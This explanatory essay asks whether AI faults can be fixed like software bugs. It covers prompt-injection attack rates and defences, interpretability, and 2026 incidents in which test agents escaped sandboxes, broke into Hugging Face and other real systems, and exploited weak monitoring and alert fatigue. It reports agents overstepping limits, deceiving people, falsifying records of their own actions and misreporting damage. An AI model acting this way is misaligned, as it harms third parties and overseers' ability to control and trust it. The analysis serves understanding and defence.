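When a barrier fails, software engineers find the fault, repair it and send out the fix. Many of them expect to do the same with a misbehaving AI model. Whether they can is a crux of the dispute. If engineers can repair a model's faults one at a time, each failure leads to a fix that makes the system safer. Otherwise, years of repairs would improve safety much less than they would in a browser or a bank's software.

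Boyd Kane's *Beliefs that are true for regular software* (October 2025, posted as beyarkay) lists five lessons from ordinary software that mislead people about AI: bugs are in the code, careful reading will find them, a fixed bug stays fixed, a program does the same thing every time, and a specification written in advance can rule out bad behaviour. Kane was writing for people outside the field. Several programmers who discussed the essay on the forum Hacker News objected more to its flattering description of software than to its description of AI.

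### Finding the fault

When a billing program charges the wrong tax, a programmer can trace the error to the line that causes it. But when a language model gives wrong tax advice, the code that runs it may be working perfectly, because that code only combines the input with an enormous set of stored numbers. Manheim (2024), in *AI Is Not Software*, explains that developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm then "grows" the model. Nobody chooses the numbers; the algorithm has the model predict the next word of a text, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely, and repeats this for trillions of words. Each number ends up contributing to many different answers, so the bad tax advice isn't stored in any single place.

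Reading the training data instead isn't practical. Kane calculates that one popular collection would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. Even then, the reader could rarely trace a behaviour to particular passages, because most behaviour comes from the combined effect of many passages.

A commenter called alganet replied that reading the code often fails to reveal bugs in ordinary software too, especially when several processes run at once. Two cash machines may each check an account's balance before either has recorded a withdrawal, and both pay out. Every line of code looks correct, and the fault appears only when the timing is unlucky. Kane exempts such systems from the generalizations in footnotes, but another commenter, pavel_lishin, thought the exemptions covered most software written for decades.

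The programmers are right about that, but in ordinary software engineers usually find the cause. Once an engineer understands the cash machine fault, she can make the second machine wait for the first and show that the two withdrawals no longer overlap. A model's developers often never find the cause of a bad answer. They train the model on more examples of good answers and check whether the bad answer has gone away.

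### Keeping it fixed

Fixed bugs return in ordinary software as well. One programmer in the Hacker News discussion mentioned the long list of "regressions" at work, things that worked until somebody changed something else. Engineers guard against them by writing a test for each fault they fix and running it after every later change. Developers can test a model in the same way, but further training changes numbers that affect many behaviours, so correcting one behaviour can make another worse.

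Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had got worse in some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The company responded largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat service gives the model, and left retraining for future releases. The change probably helped users of the chat service quickly, but it didn't help customers who reach the model through their own programs, which don't include those instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites comparable regressions documented by OpenAI and describes them as a pattern across the leading companies.

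By contrast, an industrial controls engineer on Hacker News described looking for a worn switch or a crushed cable when a 30-year-old machine stops working, because the program has done the same job for decades and people found its faults long ago. A model left alone wouldn't wear out either, but companies replace their models every few months and users keep asking them new things, so no model does the same work for 30 years.

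Kane's fourth belief, that a program does the same thing every time, is the weakest contrast between trained models and other software. A model can answer the same request differently because the surrounding program usually picks each word partly at random. Engineers can make those choices repeatable, and a commenter on Manheim's essay pointed out that people do test models this way. The more serious difficulty is that adding a question mark can change the answer, so passing a test is good evidence about the wording tested but weaker evidence about other wordings.

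On specifications, alganet replied by asking whether Kane had read *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book about software projects that go wrong. Programs often fail to meet their specifications, but programmers can usually write one, and for small pieces of software they can prove that the program meets it. Kane's example of a rule for AI is that it should never tell a user to commit a crime. Nobody has an exact definition of that rule, so nobody can prove that a model follows it. Manheim adds that developers don't build a model feature by feature, and often learn what it can do only after training it.

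### Controlling what the model can reach

Engineers can write an ordinary program that limits what the model's output can do, and they can check and repair that program by the usual methods. This is a better answer than pointing out that other software is bad too.

A systems engineer made this case in a comment on Manheim's essay. In the engineer's field, every component has some chance of failing, and designers add spares until the whole system is reliable enough. Tesla's Cybertruck, for example, has two steering motors, each with its own controller and power supply. The engineer wrote that engineers can build an "outer framework" of software around an AI model to track how confident the model is and whether the situation resembles its training. If confidence is low or the situation is unfamiliar, the software takes over and applies the brakes.

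Manheim replied that such a design doesn't mean anyone controls the AI, "just that it's being constrained by the system". Both have a point, because they are talking about different things. Training and instructions affect the model's behaviour (what it tries to do). Permissions, network rules and the outer program determine its reach (what happens when it tries). Kane's five contrasts apply mainly to behaviour, while a fault in the outer program is an ordinary bug that can be traced to a line of code.

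The systems engineer expected people to build tighter frameworks wherever an AI had real authority. A car's outer program can safely stop the car and has only a short list of actions to supervise. A coding agent can write any program, so its outer program has far more to check. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist who comments as tptacek, argued on Hacker News that almost none of Kane's points apply directly to coding agents, because people supervise them or ought to. That was a reasonable description in October 2025, but supervision is a weaker safeguard when an agent works for a day between reviews.

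### Prompt injection

Prompt injection shows the difference between behaviour and reach. It is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's private files.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Careless websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so visitors could add commands of their own. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of words, and training only makes it more likely to treat them differently. According to Superalign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned for this reason that nobody may ever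 fully solve the problem inside the model. Even if Pope is right that training is not an adversary, the model still faces adversaries in the people who write these emails.

Martin Alderson, who writes about software, argued in September 2026 that AI companies have been applying the wrong standard. He was responding to Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had written that the company had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice, citing a benchmark on which attackers given 15 attempts got through to the model Opus 5 in 2 percent of cases. Alderson says that in security "a fix has to be complete", and that nobody would call SQL injection fixed if the fix worked 99.99 percent of the time. He accepts that no whole system is perfectly secure, but he expects the repair for a known hole to work every time.

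If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.02, which gives p ≈ 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.

The attacker reaches even odds of at least one success after n attempts, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.5, which gives n ≈ 515.

Alderson roughly estimated that an attack takes about 500 attempts on average, a chance of "1 in 500" per attempt. His 500 is close to the 515 attempts that give an attacker even odds of success. The average number needed is higher, about 740, because an unlucky attacker may need thousands. So "1 in 500" overstates the chance per attempt by about half. The correction barely affects his argument, since a criminal can send 515 emails in a minute.

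The assumption of independence matters more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier benchmark by the same security company, Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within a hundred. Some targets were probably easy to break while others resisted every attempt. If Opus 5 is similar, the estimate of 515 attempts is too low for most targets and much too high for the weakest.

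The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* confirms the 2 percent figure and puts the previous model, Opus 4.8, at 5.5 percent. By the same calculation, an attacker would have had a 50 percent chance of succeeding against Opus 4.8 after about 184 attempts, so the improvement is large. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is impressive, but if attacks truly had a 2 percent chance of success in each scenario, all 129 would still fail about 7 percent of the time.

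The benchmark comes from a field whose researchers test models fairly hard. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, ran a large public competition in attacks of this kind. Newer results mostly continue the trend. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the benchmark Cherny had cited. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figure for resisting instructions hidden in outside content, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show which company is ahead. In November, PromptArmor, a company that sells security products, reported in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks had worked on leading models from every provider.

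Cherny's fuller claim was about several defences together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him saying that with monitoring and other safeguards added, the success rate "drops to ~0". Whether a test finds a rate of zero depends heavily on who runs it. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded, after which one researcher designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample.

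Limiting the model's actions can meet Alderson's standard, at least for particular harms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design based on information-flow control. In this technique, an ordinary program labels data by its source, tracks the labels as the agent works, and checks them against fixed rules before any action. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could still summarize it, but the program would block any payment based on it, even if an injection in the email had completely fooled the model.

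The Economist, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, offers a simpler rule. Attackers can steal information through a model that has access to untrusted data, valuable secrets and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but many useful jobs need them all. An assistant that pays a company's suppliers has to read their invoices, look up account details and send payments. Having a person approve each payment is safer but takes up much of the time the assistant saved.

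Limiting which actions a model can take doesn't control how it carries out the ones it is still allowed. A model that can't send money, for example, can still write a misleading summary. This matters little if the only worry is a thief manipulating the model by email, but it matters a great deal if the worry is that the model itself has the wrong goals.

### Reading the model's internals

Trained models would be more like ordinary software if people could read them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, originally aimed to make this possible. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

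Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses tools that do this in monitors that run on its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

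*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry real information. In a check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Because training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

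The need for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Yet the tools seem to have played no part in explaining the break-in of July 2026. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the word "interpretability" never appears in METR's 91-page report. METR's investigators could not even question the main model involved.

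Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most of the neurons, the small units of calculation, in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters finds the work impressive but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to the big companies' models, whose designs are secret. Understanding each neuron also might not reveal faults like the one in the cash machine program, which came from how the parts ran together.

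### What would settle the question

Repairing a model with a known fault would do more to settle the disagreement than another low benchmark score, because both sides already agree that scores are improving. One team could, for example, train a hidden goal into a model. A second team would then have to find the cause of the fault inside the model, remove it, and say beforehand which other behaviours the repair would change. Attackers who knew about the repair would get months to try to bring the fault back, and the repair would also have to survive the model's next round of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made a start on finding the cause, since AI agents equipped with their translator did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. If the later steps worked repeatedly, on different kinds of faults, alignment researchers would have much less reason to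 say that a model can't be patched.

The equivalent fix for prompt injection would be a model built so that text from an untrusted source cannot act as an instruction, along with an explanation of why it can't, as exists for databases.

Practitioners could also win the argument without repairing any models, by showing that agents remain useful under strict limits on what they can access. A company could measure this now by counting how often its staff have to loosen those limits to get work done. A model's unfixable faults matter much less if this is rare, but if it happens every day, the company is still relying on the model's behaviour.

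## Whether the AI break-ins of 2026 were engineering mistakes

In July 2026, the strict limits OpenAI was relying on to contain a large number of AI agents failed. Hundreds of agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many security engineers concluded that OpenAI had built its test environment badly, while many people who study AI risk concluded that models are becoming too capable to contain. Both groups were reading the same few documents, so the incident can help identify their underlying disagreement.

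### What happened in July

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which it has to turn into a working attack and use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them with what OpenAI (2026) calls "reduced cyber refusals" and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

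The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get and left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By the end of May some had used the service to get onto the internet, and in late June some gained administrator control of the service. On July 4 their traffic took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7.

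By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet, this time through a previously unknown flaw. Between July 10 and 13 they got into Hugging Face with login credentials that users had left exposed online, then used flaws in the company's systems to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private data and code. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it still didn't know who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had gone to the police. OpenAI noticed strange activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it to the attack the next day and announced the link on July 21.

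OpenAI first said that the agents had been after the test's solutions. But an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that the agents already knew how to work out the flag for any task, having learned this in less than four hours (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had read the research paper that describes the test and concluded from it that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag, so they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have handed in the flags and received full marks. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

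About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part. A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

METR's report is the fullest independent account, but it leaves out much of what the two groups most want to know. The three investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removal. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how training had produced the behaviour, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of both.

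The investigators also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI and Hugging Face had their own records, so the broad facts are fairly reliable, but the accounts of what individual agents were thinking are less certain.

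### The engineering reading

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, then put a shared service with internet access inside the boundary where every agent could reach it. The first message board required no hacking, because any store that many agents can read and write can serve as one. Many agents also logged in to the service with the same credential, so the service could not tell them apart.

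Horatau points out that browser engineers, such as Chrome's, expect a sandbox to fail eventually and plan for it. He says OpenAI trained a model to find and exploit flaws, gave it an environment with a weak boundary, and then "acted surprised". The earlier intrusion was also poorly cleaned up. Material left over from it was still readable on July 19, when agents running on a different model found the material and used it to regain administrator control.

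Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar criticism in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). She once audited safety systems for nuclear plants, which often rely on air gaps. She says an environment that can download packages was never truly sealed. In *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blames the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the first warning signs.

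OpenAI can fairly be blamed for the design even though nobody knew about the flaw, because a reviewer could have seen the risk without finding it. A threat model that listed the agents as possible attackers would have shown that a single service separated thousands of agents skilled at hacking from the internet. A competent reviewer would have rejected that design, or at least demanded a second barrier. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in its report that no single control should count as fully robust, and its new design puts two separate layers of network isolation around risky work.

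OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this behaviour.

The test itself was faulty as well. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and METR found that many tasks in the set cannot be solved in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

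(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, far fewer agents would have gone looking for another way to pass.

### The capability reading

OpenAI repaired its package service before the attack on Hugging Face, but the repair lasted about a day. This is probably the best evidence that the break-ins were more than engineering mistakes. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thinks companies should build stronger containment and also prepare for a time when best practice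 isn't good enough.

A security engineer would say that OpenAI repeated the mistake of elspood's client, which kept adding known attacks to a filter. OpenAI blocked the routes it had seen but left every agent connected to the same shared service. That is a fair criticism, but elspood's client had a year between successful attacks.

The capability explanation also depends on what the agents were inclined to do. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and co-founder of the safety nonprofit LawZero, says that models "often explicitly circumvent or break the rules" as they become more autonomous. Nolan also reports that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often.

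OpenAI's review of its own training supports Bengio. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied the original and earned a high score, so training reinforced the behavior. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A sandbox review would not have caught this, because the fault was in what OpenAI was rewarding.

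When OpenAI gave its models the setup and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but less so for anyone running tens of thousands of agents that can share what they find. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to discover the credentials and post them for the others.

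Agents also got each other to set aside their reservations. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". This is a reason to worry about plans to have one copy of a model approve another's actions.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Nolan that the agents had followed the goal they were given in the cleverest way they could find. He said he saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) took much the same view of both OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's.

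Ó hÉigeartaigh was speaking the day after OpenAI's first statement. A month later, METR reported that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7 percent had falsified some entries, apparently as small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader and never about fooling people, so he still seems to be right that they had no hidden goal. But they were dishonest, and a falsified record would mislead a human reader just as well as a grader.

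### What each reading predicts

Horatau makes the two readings easier to reconcile by conceding that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability result is "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in". The break-in needed both a flaw and agents able to find it and inclined to use it, so it makes little sense to argue over which was the real cause. A much weaker model in the same sandbox would probably have failed its tasks and stopped there. The same agents in a sealed sandbox could have cheated on the test but could not have reached Hugging Face.

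These readings lead to different predictions. If the engineers are right that the environment matters most, break-ins should happen mostly where somebody left an opening, and well-built environments should keep containing models as they improve. If capability matters most, a barrier that stopped one generation of models should fail against the next, even if nobody makes a new mistake. If the models' inclinations matter, different models should behave differently when they meet the same opening. The other cases from 2026 allow a rough check of these predictions.

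### Cases where the way out was open

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in six test runs, in which its models broke into the systems of real organizations. All three involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. At least two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins.

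Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so the six amount to about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of those runs may never have led it towards a real target, so the rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack a stranger.

The Meta incident came from the same mistake by Irregular, a testing company, as the Anthropic one, although newspapers often listed them as separate warnings. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access (Fortune, 2026). In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and called its actions "an autonomous attack". Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by Shepparton News, that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed and that no model had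 escaped from a sandbox.

These cases fit the engineers' prediction well, since no barrier had to fail. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

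Google had three similar cases. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's model ended each intrusion after determining that it had entered a real company's systems. Google disclosed the cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, and the account of the model stopping comes from Google itself.

On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep believing what suits its task, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view is more convincing because the open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had identified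 them as real.

The case that fits the engineering reading least well comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. But in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

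Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is less reliable than it looks, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Some of the instructions wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. They deceived real people without being told to, although AISI is not sure how far they understood that the people were real. This deception went further than anything METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, but it still served the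 assigned task, so it was not scheming in Ó hÉigeartaigh's sense either.

### Cases where a barrier had to fail

Only a few cases test whether a working barrier can hold. The best known is from April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) makes clear that the researchers had instructed the model to attempt an escape. Booth's article doesn't mention this and presents the case as a model gaining unauthorized access. The escape required a "moderately sophisticated" attack. The test shows that the model was able to get out, but the only evidence that it would have tried unasked is that it also published details online of what it had done.

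According to Nolan, another OpenAI model did get around its sandbox without being asked. It posted test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, when it should have posted them to an internal channel. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused the model. The harm was trivial, but the incident was separate from the ExploitGym attack, so July's impossible tasks can't explain it.

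The best evidence for the engineers' view comes from Anthropic's August review of its own tests. Automated monitors searched recent runs in the company's sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. Models did exploit misconfigurations, but they compromised nothing beyond the sandbox. This suggests that a better-built environment can contain today's models. However, Anthropic was reporting on itself, and its tests may not have involved anything like 1,200 persistent agents pooling their discoveries.

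To test where the inclination comes from, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on, or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. Faulty exercises are an engineering mistake too, and apparently a common one. When Anthropic checked its training exercises in the spring, it flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat.

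So the engineers may be right that the break-ins came from mistakes, but in a broader sense than they usually intend. Some of the important mistakes are made in training. They change what the model is inclined to do, and inspecting the sandbox will not reveal them. A company can fix a faulty training exercise as easily as a faulty network rule, but the model may already have learned from the exercise.

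On the capability reading, barriers will fail as models improve. AISI's tests on simulated networks give this reading some support. According to OpenAI's first statement, those tests show that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks, and the July break-in implies that they can do the same against real systems.

However, attacking a network is a different problem from escaping a small sandbox with almost nothing in it. A more direct test would be to have each new generation of models try to escape the same carefully built sandbox. If models began to escape even though nobody had made a new mistake, the engineers would have to accept that good design was no longer enough.

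## Whether organizations will keep and use the controls they have

Even a well-designed sandbox won't contain an agent if its owner loosens the restrictions to save time or lets the agent continue after an alarm. Many practitioners who think engineers could build a boundary around today's AI agents doubt that companies would pay for it, maintain it and enforce it when it got in the way. Alderson writes that every security specialist he knows would have rejected the design of OpenAI's sandbox. He is less sure that anyone listens to such people "when they say stop the run."

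### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had at least two warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym hacking test and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents first got into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on July 11.

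Alderson says that the most important control that day "worked perfectly", and then the run carried on. In OpenAI's account, the people who answered the alert advised continuing, and nothing suggests that managers overruled the security staff. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but they may have thought that an agent taking a hacking test was bound to set off alarms.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and got out through a different flaw. Stopping it in June would have helped mainly if that had led someone to ask why so many agents could reach the same service.

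Restarting the tests on July 7 may have been the worse mistake. By then the package service had collapsed, and responders had found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They opened a security incident on the evening of July 5 and had a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not grasp its significance. But one OpenAI team had seen an agent using it in May, and the June responders had also identified it.

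### Why people stop believing alarms

In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The warnings concerned flawed training exercises, such as ones a model could cheat on, rather than break-ins. Because of the dismissals, some flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring, the company had been producing exercises faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on each one the monitors flagged.

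Reviewers can make this mistake even when the detector is good. Suppose a company runs its agents 100,000 times, and 10 of those runs include a real attempt to escape. The detector catches 90 percent of the real attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless runs:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The reviewers receive about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. Someone who dismissed them all unread would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Checking them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about six weeks. After hundreds of false alarms, people usually stop looking closely, which security staff call alert fatigue.

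A detector that caught every real attempt would add only one true alarm. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, because about 1 alarm in 12 would then be real.

Real searches can be far larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts (1.9 percent) for closer review. A person working full time would need about 77 years to read them at one minute each. Anthropic used its own models to help with the review, but an incident that happened in January still wasn't found until August. AI reviewers don't get bored, but they can make other kinds of mistakes, as METR's investigators found when they used AI agents to read OpenAI's transcripts.

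On June 27, the responders took the alarm seriously and understood much of what was happening, so alert fatigue does not explain the outcome, and a better detector would not have changed it. They needed a rule about which findings required them to stop a run.

### Why isolation wears away

OpenAI let its agents reach the package service because some of their work required outside software. According to the technical report, the controls "balanced security and utility" as the company understood the threat at the time. A company can expect to face this choice repeatedly, since an agent with more access can usually do more. Each new permission brings an immediate benefit, but the risk is uncertain and may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face.

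Software developers have already given up many of the controls they have. In *The AI threat is real*, the consultant Bowley writes that they normally run coding agents on their own laptops, often with administrator rights and probably with credentials for live systems. Their employers want many agents working in parallel, and nobody will approve every request, so developers turn the checks off. Bowley considers talk of extinction a distraction, but is alarmed by how carelessly companies are connecting today's AI to everything they own.

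Stopping an agent also costs money. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and ending such a run early wastes computing time and delays anyone waiting for the results. The person on call can see the waste and delay immediately, but will probably never learn of a break-in that stopping the run prevented.

A service that other work depends on is even harder to switch off. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI took the package service offline only after it had failed. Later in July the company removed the service from that research environment altogether, so it could do without it there when it had a strong enough reason.

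OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. It stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the alert of July 19, and by July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version of the model still running, and shut that down on July 29. In 2023, Steve Newman had guessed that AI companies kept unlisted experimental copies of their models.

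### What companies let their agents do

The best-known failure in ordinary business happened in July 2025, a year before the break-ins, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), but it still had the access it needed to do so.

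The engineer Vanlightly adds that the agent told Lemkin he could not get the data back. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. An operator would conclude that an experimental tool should be kept away from live data and should not be relied on for an account of the damage. These lessons are not new and don't require any research on AI.

Surveys suggest that many companies grant this kind of access. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Ninety-four percent were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33 percent gave agents the least access the job required, so at least 61 percent were confident without following that rule. Some of them may have had good reason, since the rule is strict and some of these companies periodically review their agents' permissions. But 65 percent said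 an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29 percent of those cases had a measurable effect on the business.

Security Point Break (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which nearly three quarters said agents often get more access than they need. Only 22 percent said their organizations applied access rules to agents very consistently, and 68 percent could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, apparently describing the same survey, adds that agents often inherit access meant for a human. An agent using an accountant's login has the accountant's access, and the records may show only the accountant's name.

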